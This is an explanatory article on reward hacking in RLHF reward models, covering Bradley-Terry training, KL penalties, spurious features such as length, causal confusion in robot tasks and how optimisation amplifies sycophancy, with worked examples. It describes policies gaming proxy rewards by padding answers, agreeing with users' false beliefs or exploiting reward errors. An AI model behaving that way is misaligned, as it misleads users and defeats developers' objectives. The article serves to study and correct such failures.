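# Reward hacking of scalar reward models: how spurious correlations replace human preferences

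## How a scalar reward model is trained and used

A scalar reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Reward models are central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that companies have used to train ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many other chatbots. RLHF suits tasks where most people can say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Trained on a limited number of these judgements, a reward model can score any response, and developers then train a chatbot to produce responses with high scores.

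However, the score can depend on features that merely accompany good answers. For instance, longer answers often win comparisons, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. The chatbot then writes longer answers whether or not the extra words help, which researchers call reward hacking.

### From comparisons to a score

Training a reward model starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and people who compare its responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the classic account. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and asked them to rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, and the training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The labels now usually come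 from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026).

To build the reward model, developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model. The new layer produces a single number at each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of probabilities for the next token. The standard recipe uses only the number at the last token of the response. Developers still apply this recipe to large models. For example, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models, describes a reward model made of a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear predictor on top.

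Fitting this model requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference into a probability, with 50% at a difference of zero. Training then minimises the loss

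−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

averaged over all the comparisons. The loss is small when the chosen response already has a much higher score than the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% probability that a rater will choose A. The loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the rater chooses A, and −log 0.31, or about 1.17, if the rater chooses B. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other's. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the rater did not choose, which is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 0.69 if the rater chose B, so the choices that the model predicted were least likely change it most. *Reinforcement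 Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a single pass through the data as the most common practice, because further passes tend to overfit.

The loss depends only on how well the reward model predicts people's choices. Any property of the text that helps predict those choices can be used to lower the loss, whether or not it was the reason for them, and the comparisons often do not show whether it was.

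Scores are also meaningful only as differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 11.2, but the prediction is still 69%. Since every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt wouldn't change the loss either. A sonnet that scores 3.1 is therefore not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 0.4. Because the loss doesn't determine a zero point, InstructGPT's developers chose one by shifting the scores so that the responses their contractors had written averaged 0.

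The number also carries no reasons. A rater who chose A for its accuracy and a rater who chose it for its friendly tone leave the same label. Even the strength of a preference is usually lost. Lambert notes that when raters mark responses on a five-point scale, developers commonly keep only which response won. There are still good reasons to collect comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising attorneys assess language-model answers to 30 legal tasks, both by comparing them and by scoring them against a list of criteria. The comparisons recovered the intended order of quality in 67% of judgements, against 54% for the criteria, and took less than half the time. The drawback, as Yang and colleagues point out, is that aggregated preferences are harder to audit or break down into criteria. A reward model aggregates preferences in this way, so researchers have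 to run experiments to find out why a response scored 2.0.

Two common alternatives change part of this design. A generative judge is a language model prompted to explain how responses compare and then give a verdict. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### From a score to a policy

In reinforcement learning, developers train a language model, called the policy, and keep a frozen copy of it from before this stage, called the reference policy. Training repeats a loop in which the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses in place of human raters.

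Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the quantity to maximise is, on average,

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where y is a response from the policy, π(y | x) is its probability under the policy and π_ref(y | x) its probability under the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat. Suppose a response has a score of 2.0 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference policy to produce it. The log ratio is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the response counts for 1.7.

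The KL penalty is used because the reward model is most reliable on text like its training data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of responses from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, and optimisation tends to magnify any errors the score has on text unlike its training data. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used a KL penalty in 2026.

Best-of-n sampling uses the same score without further training. It draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest. If four responses score 0.3, 1.2, 2.0 and 0.9, the user sees the third. A larger n means stronger selection, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used values up to 2,048. At equal average reward, human raters found the results of best-of-n and reinforcement learning similar in quality, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy further from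 the reference policy in KL divergence. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores and involves no training algorithm that could add its own effects, so it is convenient for studying a reward model in isolation.

### Reward hacking and spurious features

The proxy reward is the score the reward model gives, and the true reward is what developers want that score to measure. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it. Despite the name, it requires no intent, because the loop described above makes high-scoring text more probable, whatever the score depends on. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In reward hacking, the score itself is the wrong target, so a policy may earn high scores on new prompts too.

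A spurious feature is a property of a response that correlates with human preference in the data, although changing it alone does not change the true reward. Length can be such a feature, since people may prefer longer answers for the additional useful content they contain. To test whether a reward model gives credit for length itself, one has to change the length and hold everything else fixed.

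In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether length alone can lead a reward model to favour a wrong answer. They used school mathematics problems, where a solution can grow longer without becoming less correct. They took correct solutions averaging about 171 words, had a language model pad them to about 477, and checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one of ordinary length. An older reward model picked the correct solution more often when it was padded, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, picked it less often. A reward model can therefore penalise a spurious feature as well as reward it, and trying to remove the reward may create the penalty.

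### Three reasons why a reward model might favour length

Suppose that a reward model does give longer responses higher scores. That finding is compatible with three quite different facts about people.

The reward model may favour length when the raters do not, which is a model error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with pairs of responses to the same question. In a pair about the benefits of exercise, one response says in ten words that it improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The other takes 41 words to say much the same, with phrases such as "muscular fortification" and "notable reductions in cortisol levels". The models favoured the wordier version in 60.1% of such pairs, and the reward models often disagreed with the majority of three human raters. The longer exercise response also adds jargon and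 a recommendation of 30 minutes a day, which shows how hard it is to vary length alone. The raters' own verdicts can serve as the standard for correcting a model error of this kind.

Another possibility is that raters favour length by mistake, and would not if they were better informed or more careful. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct, and varied the length of the accompanying explanation. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Longer answers could therefore win comparisons by seeming more likely to be correct, but the experiment did not test this because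 it measured confidence and not preference.

*Style Over Substance* (2023) comes closer, since its judges chose between answers. Human judges often favoured longer answers, experts less so than others, and crowd workers were poor at checking facts. Attention matters as well as expertise. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), some annotators rated only overall quality, while others also had to look for specific errors. The second group's overall scores matched those errors more closely. The paper considers that group primed and treats the first group's scores as unbiased, but the second group could also be seen as more careful, so it is not obvious which conditions reveal what a rater actually prefers.

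Fitting the data more closely does not correct rater error, because a reward model that predicted every verdict perfectly would also reproduce the raters' mistakes.

People may also simply want the longer answer. This is a genuine preference if it persists when only length varies and the person knows what matters to the choice. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove length bias, but concedes that users sometimes ask for long answers and often favour detail, and leaves open whether human preference is independent of length. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) examined 50 written justifications from experts and 50 from crowd annotators. Experts named completeness as decisive twice as often, while crowd annotators tended to prefer short, direct answers that might leave things out. Here, the people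 who knew more wanted more content, which takes more words. This need not conflict with the finding that experts are less swayed by length, since someone who knows a subject can spot both padding and omissions. If developers train a reward model to ignore length where people want the detail, they lower the true reward.

Whether length counts as spurious therefore depends on whose judgement defines the true reward. If the true reward is what people want when they know what matters to the choice, length is spurious under both model error and rater error. If it is the raters' verdicts as given, only model error counts as a fault. Ratings alone are seldom enough to tell which case applies. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, annotators gave higher marks to longer responses until repetition became a problem, which could be because they valued the added content or because length impressed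 them. One dataset can also contain more than one case, because a request for an essay calls for a longer response than a yes-or-no question.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theoretical work examines what comparisons can reveal in principle and how errors in the score change during optimisation. Audits of preference data show how often a feature accompanies the chosen response, but not why. To test whether the reward model itself depends on a feature, researchers compare its scores on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that feature. Such a dependence may be harmless, so researchers have to optimise a policy against the reward model to find out whether the dependence affects the policy's behaviour.

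None of this separates a rater error from a genuine preference. To do that, researchers have to vary what raters know, or how closely they look, and see whether the preference persists. Deployed systems provide evidence that the problem arises outside the laboratory, but the cause is harder to isolate because so many things change between two versions of a commercial chatbot. Attempted repairs also test the diagnosis, because if a feature was spurious, people should be no less satisfied once the reward model stops rewarding it.

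## Theory: why comparisons do not separate a shortcut from a preference

A reward model can predict people's choices as well as the data allow and still reward something people do not care about, because many scoring rules make the same predictions. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind collected would leave only one possible value for it. Comparisons identify only some properties of a reward, so when training produces a single reward model, something other than people's choices determines the others.

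### What comparisons determine

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has a formal proposition about the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt. This constant does no harm when developers train a policy, because it shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally and so cannot change which one scores highest.

A more serious gap is that comparisons may not determine which feature the model rewards. Suppose a reward model's score is a × quality + b × length, and that in every training pair the two responses differ by the same amount in length as in quality, in suitable units. Only the sum a + b then affects the predictions. If a sum of 1 fits best, the weights a = 1 and b = 0 fit as well as a = 0 and b = 1, or a = 2 and b = −1. The first model rewards only quality, the second rewards only length, and the third rewards quality but penalises length. Held-out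 pairs from the same source cannot distinguish them, because length and quality move together there too. The models' predictions differ only on pairs where the difference in length does not match the difference in quality, such as a good answer and a padded copy of it.

The same ambiguity affects other kinds of machine learning. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. An agent trained on it can confuse running right with getting the coin, since both earn the same reward as long as the coin stays there.

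Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets out conditions under which comparisons would show what causes a preference. One condition is that every combination of the relevant features occurs in the data. Answers that are both complete and succinct are rare, for instance, so it is hard to learn how much people value each property. Another condition is that no hidden trait of the raters influences both the texts they judge and how they judge them. This condition often fails when people write their own prompts. For example, medical experts ask technical questions and also like technical answers, so a reward model could wrongly learn that everyone likes jargon.

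To test the effect of correlated features, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They labeled pairs of responses using a true reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following three quarters, then trained reward models on sets of pairs with different correlations between the two features. Models trained on pairs with no correlation chose correctly in 69.3% of new pairs of the same kind and 64.5% of pairs with a negative correlation. When the training correlation was 0.9, accuracy was slightly lower on new pairs of the same kind, at 67.6%, but much lower on negatively correlated pairs, at 57.8%. Unlimited data would still have separated the features, because they were never perfectly correlated, but the finite dataset contained too few pairs in which they disagreed. In UltraFeedback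 as a whole, the correlation is 0.63.

### Causal confusion in simulated robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) ran the first systematic study of this problem in preference learning, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, on three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Each task had a known true reward, so they could label comparisons without human raters and check the results. They generated good and bad behaviour by mixing random actions into an expert policy, and labelled 52,326 pairs for each task. They then fitted a small neural network to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model and trained a policy on the network's score for a million steps.

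| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success of policy trained on the learned reward | Success of policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so reinforcement learning was not at fault. In the reaching task, it gave an average of 45.0 to a policy that folded the arm and spun it, and 3.4 to the policy trained on the true reward. Fast movement correlated slightly with high reward in the training data, and the spinning arm moved far faster than anything in those data. In the feeding task, the spoon had usually approached the mouth from the front in training. The network learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. Signed distance becomes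 negative once the spoon passes the mouth, so the policy moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

Tien and colleagues also found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved performance on the reaching task but not on the feeding task, where the main error involved an input that did matter. Hiding the food from the reward model cut success at the feeding task from 97.3% to 4.0%, even though a policy trained on the true reward reached 99.0% without seeing the food. Adding noise to the preferences also made the policies much worse while test accuracy stayed high. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

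These figures show that a reward model can fail badly even with ample data and correct labels, and that ordinary test accuracy may not reveal the failure. Because the networks were small and the labels synthetic, the figures cannot be used to estimate how often a chatbot's reward model will fail. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied the same causal analysis to language, with length as the irrelevant feature. They also warn that a reward model can score almost perfectly on held-out comparisons by using a shortcut that those comparisons share with the training set.

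### Four routes by which a spurious feature gains weight

**Raters favour the feature.** Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's choice with the equation

log odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (R_A − R_B),

where R is the value the rater would assign after full consideration, β is the attention the rater pays to that value, and η is a pull towards one response for other reasons. Suppose that each response has some superficial appeal, b, such as a familiar format, and that η is the difference in appeal. A reward model with the score βR + b then reproduces the raters' choices exactly. The fit is perfect, and the score includes the superficial appeal. It also ranks the worse response higher whenever the difference in appeal outweighs the difference in value.

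We cannot tell from comparisons alone how much of a score is appeal. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time, the log odds are about 0.41. With β at 1, this could mean that A is better by 0.41 and has no extra appeal, or that the two are equally good and A has 0.41 more appeal. A could even be worse by 1 and have 1.41 more appeal. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some assignment of appeal accounts for the observed choices.

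Uneven attention can mislead a reward model even if raters are not biased toward a shortcut. In Xing's example, A is the best of three responses and C the worst. Raters easily notice B's advantage over C but find A's advantages hard to see. If they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%, the majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model still gives B the highest score because B beats C so often. A close vote can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice.

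**The feature correlates with quality, which the reward model measures imperfectly.** Raters may not care about length, but if better answers tend to be longer, length helps predict which answer they chose. The weight the reward model gives length depends on how well it can assess quality directly, as the worked example below shows.

A feature can mark how developers built the dataset. *RRM* (2024) demonstrates this by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen responses in a training set. If no rejected response starts that way, a larger weight on the phrase always lowers the loss, whatever the raters thought of it. A real dataset can acquire a similar marker by accident, for example if its chosen and rejected responses come from different language models.

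**The feature comes from the pretrained base model.** In the earlier case, the best weights sum to 1, and quality and length always differ by the same amount, so each training step changes both weights equally. If both weights start at 0, they end at 0.5 each. If quality starts at 0 and length at 0.6, they end at 0.2 and 0.8, which fits the data just as well. A large language model has billions of weights, but the comparisons may similarly leave some of its initial tendencies in place. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that different base models led to different rewards even when the preference data was identical. More data narrowed the difference but did not always remove it.

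### A worked example of imperfectly measured quality

An invented example shows how a reward model can give weight to length even though raters ignore it. Let q be the quality of a response and l its length, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.5. Raters always choose the response with the higher q. The reward model has only a noisy measurement of quality, s = q + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and is independent of everything else.

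The best linear prediction of q from s and l has the form a·s + b·l. The reading s has variance 2, its covariance with q is 1, and its covariance with l is 0.5. The least-squares weights therefore satisfy

2a + 0.5b = 1  
0.5a + b = 0.5,

which gives a = 3/7 ≈ 0.43 and b = 2/7 ≈ 0.29. Length gets a positive weight because it contains information about quality that the noisy reading lacks. The score now treats an increase of 1.5 in length as equal to an increase of 1 in actual quality.

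A reward model trained on comparisons would not recover the values 0.43 and 0.29, because the loss depends on the odds of a choice, not on the units of q. If the features are normally distributed, the model would recover the three-to-two ratio between these values. The overall scale would depend on how predictable the choices are.

The weight on length also improves accuracy on held-out comparisons. With normally distributed features, a model that uses only the reading s picks the better of two responses 75.0% of the time, and adding length raises this to 77.3%. A developer who chose between the two models by test accuracy would choose the one that rewards length. But its advantage depends on length staying correlated with quality. If the two became uncorrelated, its accuracy would fall to 72.1%, and if their correlation became −0.5, it would fall to 66.7%. The model that uses only s would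 stay at 75.0% in both cases.

More comparisons of the same kind would not reduce the weight on length, because 0.43 and 0.29 are already the weights that unlimited data would give. If the reading of quality were more accurate, with a noise variance of 0.1 instead of 1, the weight on length would fall from 0.29 to 0.06. With no noise, it would be zero. A more capable reward model might therefore rely less on length, provided that it judged quality more accurately and not just length.

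Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, give a more general analysis. They study direct preference optimisation in a simplified linear setting, where it amounts to the same kind of regression as fitting a linear reward model. They prove that a spurious feature "generically" gets a nonzero weight, even with unlimited data, if its average value differs between chosen and rejected responses or if it correlates with features that people care about.

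In their equations, however, the two effects cancel if chosen responses are longer by exactly the amount that their measured quality predicts. This happens in the invented example when the reward model measures quality perfectly. With the noisy reading, the difference in length is twice what measured quality predicts, so length keeps its weight. A correlation between length and quality is therefore not enough to make a reward model favour length. Length must also help to predict choices after the model has accounted for everything else it can measure.

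Moya and colleagues split the resulting error into a part that shrinks as the dataset grows and a part that remains if the correlation changes after training. In one experiment, they trained a neural network on artificial features and tested it with the spurious correlation reversed. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs, according to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same team. Guessing would give 50%, so the network was mostly following the spurious features.

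### Reward that ignores the prompt

A reward model can detect some features of an answer without using the prompt. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish these prompt-independent shortcuts, such as length and an overly agreeable tone, from information that depends on the prompt. An answer's relevance, for example, depends on the question.

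One can think of a score as the sum of a part that depends only on the prompt, a part that depends only on the response, and a part that depends on how the two fit together. The prompt part cancels in every comparison, but the response part remains and can lower the loss on many unrelated prompts. If longer answers win in cooking, history and programming, a single weight on length lowers the loss in all three, while judging whether an answer is right takes different knowledge in each.

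The usual training data also do little to penalize a reward model for ignoring the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both are normally on topic. If the losing response is never a good answer to a different question, a reward model can reach high accuracy without learning to reject such answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports a related weakness in reward models for reasoning problems. It concludes from experiments with modified inputs that the scores depend more on whether a solution is internally coherent than on whether it answers the question.

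Scoring a response without considering the prompt is a mistake even for features that people care about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of conciseness, which people want more of in a summary than in creative writing. A score based on the response alone would have to apply the same ideal length to both.

### What breaks the tie

If several reward models fit the comparisons equally well, a developer can choose between them by adding an assumption from outside the data. For example, the developer might decide that length should never count, and so attribute raters' choices to quality instead. In Xing's model, the true values can be recovered from comparisons, up to scale, if raters are not swayed by superficial features and pay equal attention to every pair. Xing notes that a larger reward model or more comparisons of the same kind cannot replace such an assumption. But the assumption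 may be false. If some of the preference about length is genuine, a rule that length never counts would remove it along with the spurious part.

The other way is to collect comparisons in which only the feature varies. For the three models that rewarded quality, rewarded length and penalised length, this means giving raters pairs of equally good responses that differ by 1 in length. If the raters choose each response half the time, b must be 0, and the ordinary comparisons then imply that a is 1. A modest number of these pairs can distinguish the three models, which ordinary comparisons alone cannot do, however many are collected.

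Moya and colleagues add pairs of this kind, called ties, to the training data and pick the winner of each at random. The loss on a tie is lowest when both responses get the same score, so training reduces the weight on whatever distinguishes them. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the neural network's accuracy under the reversed correlation rose from about 25% to about 70%. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that a tie has no effect on a model that already scores both responses equally. They found that choosing the ties with the largest score differences worked better than choosing at random. In a linear model, 100 ties chosen this way gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ones.

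Removing the weight on length can make a reward model less accurate. In the worked example, a reward model that gave length no weight would be right in 75.0% of ordinary comparisons instead of 77.3%, because length carried information about quality. Moya and colleagues saw no such loss when they trained a small language model to recommend hotels, but that model could read the price, distance and star rating directly. Where quality is harder to assess, developers may have to accept lower test accuracy to get a score that a policy cannot raise by padding its answers.

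Ties also require someone to judge that two responses are equally good. A commenter on the team's post asked what happens if the available judgements reflect how good a response looks at a quick glance. The reply was that ties based on a more careful look can reduce the weight on whatever impresses people at a glance, but cannot correct errors that the careful look also misses.

Moya and colleagues assume in their proofs that people's preferences stay the same when only the spurious feature changes. For length in a real chatbot, that assumption is in dispute. If raters shown an answer and a padded copy choose the copy 60% of the time, the raters themselves favour the longer text, so the weight on length does not come only from the reward model's imperfect reading of quality, the way developers built the dataset or the base model. The raters' choices do not show whether favouring the longer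 text is a mistake.

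## Theory: what optimisation does to errors in the reward

A reward model that rewards length does no harm until developers optimise a policy against it. One can calculate the policy that an ideal optimiser would reach under RLHF's penalised objective, and so which features it would amplify and how fast.

### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

Take a single prompt, so that a policy is a list of probabilities π(y), one for each response y. The objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. With t = 1/β, the policy that maximises it is

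π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(t · r(y)) / Z(t),

where Z(t) is the average of exp(t · r) under the reference policy and makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives r(y) = β · log[π_t(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z(t). Putting that into the objective gives, for any policy π,

average score − β · KL(π, π_ref) = β · log Z(t) − β · KL(π, π_t).

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is smallest when π equals π_t, since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only between identical distributions. So π_t is the unique optimum.

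Statisticians call this reweighting an exponential tilt, and t measures its strength. At t = 0 the policy is the reference policy, and a weaker KL penalty means a larger t. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce two responses that score 2.0 and 1.2. The optimal policy produces the first 2.2 times as often as the second at t = 1, and 55 times as often at t = 5.

Real training only approximates this policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods with the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-n sampling came close to the limit, while direct preference optimisation and two common reinforcement-learning algorithms fell well short. Researchers can estimate the tilted policy without training by sampling from the reference policy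 and reweighting the samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this with 8,192 responses per prompt.

### Which features grow, and how fast

Let g(y) be any property of a response, such as its length, its quality, or a 1 if it agrees with the user and a 0 if not. Its average under π_t is N(t)/Z(t), where N(t) is the average of g · exp(t · r) under the reference policy. The quotient rule then gives

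rate of change of the average of g = E_t[g · r] − E_t[g] · E_t[r] = Cov_t(g, r),

where E_t and Cov_t are the mean and covariance over the responses of π_t. A feature therefore becomes more common for as long as it goes with higher scores among the responses the policy currently produces. The reason does not matter. The reward model may credit the feature itself, or something that accompanies it.

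If g is the proxy reward, the covariance is the proxy reward's variance, so its mean never falls as t increases. If g is the true reward, its mean rises while its covariance with the proxy reward is positive and falls once the covariance is negative. Overoptimisation begins where the covariance changes from positive to negative. Tests on the reference policy's responses measure the covariance only at t = 0, so they show whether the true reward rises or falls at first, but not how long that continues.

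In principle, samples from the reference policy can also forecast the total change in g at larger t, because that change is the covariance between g and exp(t · r) under the reference policy, divided by Z(t). *CriticHack* (2026) tests such forecasts on robots. In one task, a robot had to stack a particular cube, but its initial policy chose a cube by position. The reward model gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube was there. The tilt therefore predicted that training would amplify the error only when the wrong cube was in that position.

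### Agreement with a mistaken user

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the covariance identity to prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Suppose the reference policy agrees with the user with probability p. Let M_agree be the average of exp(t · r) over its agreeing responses, and M_correct the average over those that correct the user. Their theorem then gives

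change in the probability of agreeing = p · (1 − p) · (M_agree − M_correct) / Z(t).

The factor p · (1 − p) means that optimisation has little to amplify if the reference policy almost never agrees with the false belief. When t is small, the sign depends only on which group has the higher average score. When t is large, a few very high scores can determine it. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample. In a version with numbers added here, every agreeing response scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. If the reference policy agrees half the time, the optimum agrees 55% of the time at t = 0.5 but only 15% at t = 2, because stronger optimisation favours the corrections that score 3. If the two groups' scores were swapped, a reward model that favours correction on average could still produce more sycophancy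 under strong optimisation.

The paper relates the scores to raters' choices by assuming unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The gap in average score between agreeing and correcting responses then equals the average log odds that raters choose the agreeing one. This average can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the rest win 1% of the time. Agreeing responses win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement.

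Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they find it supportive or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the effect of shared belief is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, and that independent raters would therefore produce less sycophantic reward models.

Their experiments first tested reward models on questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, to which the user adds a wrong guess, and on conversations in which the user challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, and scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses meant to support the user had the higher average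 score. This proportion was similar across all three model sizes.

They then applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model, without the special instructions. As n grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The 30–40% figure may overstate the reward for agreement itself, because the two sets of instructions could also change the tone of the responses, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no clear error to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. Tone is less of a problem for the best-of-n result, because the covariance identity predicts the direction of change whether the reward model rewards agreement or an encouraging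 tone that accompanies it. For the same reason, the result does not show which one it rewards.

The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of the preference distribution and not a failure of reward modelling. This goes further than the experiments support, because they did not measure what raters preferred. A reward model can also come to reward agreement because of its base model, or because it judges accuracy poorly.

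The proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, where

λ = (1/t) · log(M_agree / M_correct),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerical example at t = 0.5, λ is 0.40, which brings agreement back from 55% to 50%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that agree no more often than the reference policy, this one is closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. It stops optimisation from adding sycophancy but leaves whatever the reference policy already had. It also requires developers to identify which prompts contain false beliefs and to detect agreement reliably, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The paper does not test the correction in training.

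### The two-feature example under optimisation

We can now optimise the invented reward model from the previous section, which scores a response as 0.43 · s + 0.29 · l, where s is a noisy reading of its quality q and l is its length. We assume that quality and length are jointly normal under the reference policy, with the same means of 0, variances of 1 and correlation of 0.5 as before.

The covariance of quality with the score is 3/7 + (2/7)(0.5) = 4/7 ≈ 0.57. For length it is (3/7)(0.5) + 2/7 = 0.50. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its means but leaves its variances and covariances unchanged, so every unit of t raises mean quality by 0.57 and mean length by 0.50. The variance of the score is also 4/7, so the proxy reward rises at the same rate as quality. The KL divergence is t² times half the variance of the score, or 0.286t² nats.

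If the true reward is q, the proxy and the true reward rise together without limit, though the responses get longer than they need to be.

Now suppose that the true reward is q − 0.3l², so that unusual length has a cost. A response one standard deviation longer than average loses 0.3, and one that is three standard deviations longer loses 2.7. The average of l² rises by 0.25t², so the gain in true reward is

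0.571t − 0.075t².

| t | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward and in quality | Mean length | Gain in true reward, q − 0.3l² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 3.8 | 4.15 | 2.18 | 1.90 | 1.09 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.43 | 3.00 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 18.3 | 4.57 | 4.00 | −0.23 |

The true reward peaks at t = 3.8 and then falls, although the proxy keeps rising. The same pattern appears in experiments with real language models. By t = 8 the policy is worse than the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling moves the policy about log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference, so 4.15 nats corresponds to an n of about 170.

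Ordinary tests would give little warning, because on the reference policy's responses the proxy has a correlation of 0.76 with q and 0.70 with q − 0.3l². Having raters judge by the second true reward would not help either. In this distribution l² is uncorrelated with both s and l, so the best linear prediction would keep the same two weights. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the general problem. If a reward model cannot represent the true reward exactly, unlimited data gives the best approximation on the responses it was trained on, but that approximation may be poor on the responses a later policy produces.

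A spurious weight therefore makes the true reward fall only if the feature starts to lower the true reward outside the training range, as here, or stops correlating with quality. Length could plausibly stop correlating with quality. Under the normal distribution, quality keeps rising with length indefinitely, but a language model can add words after it has run out of useful content.

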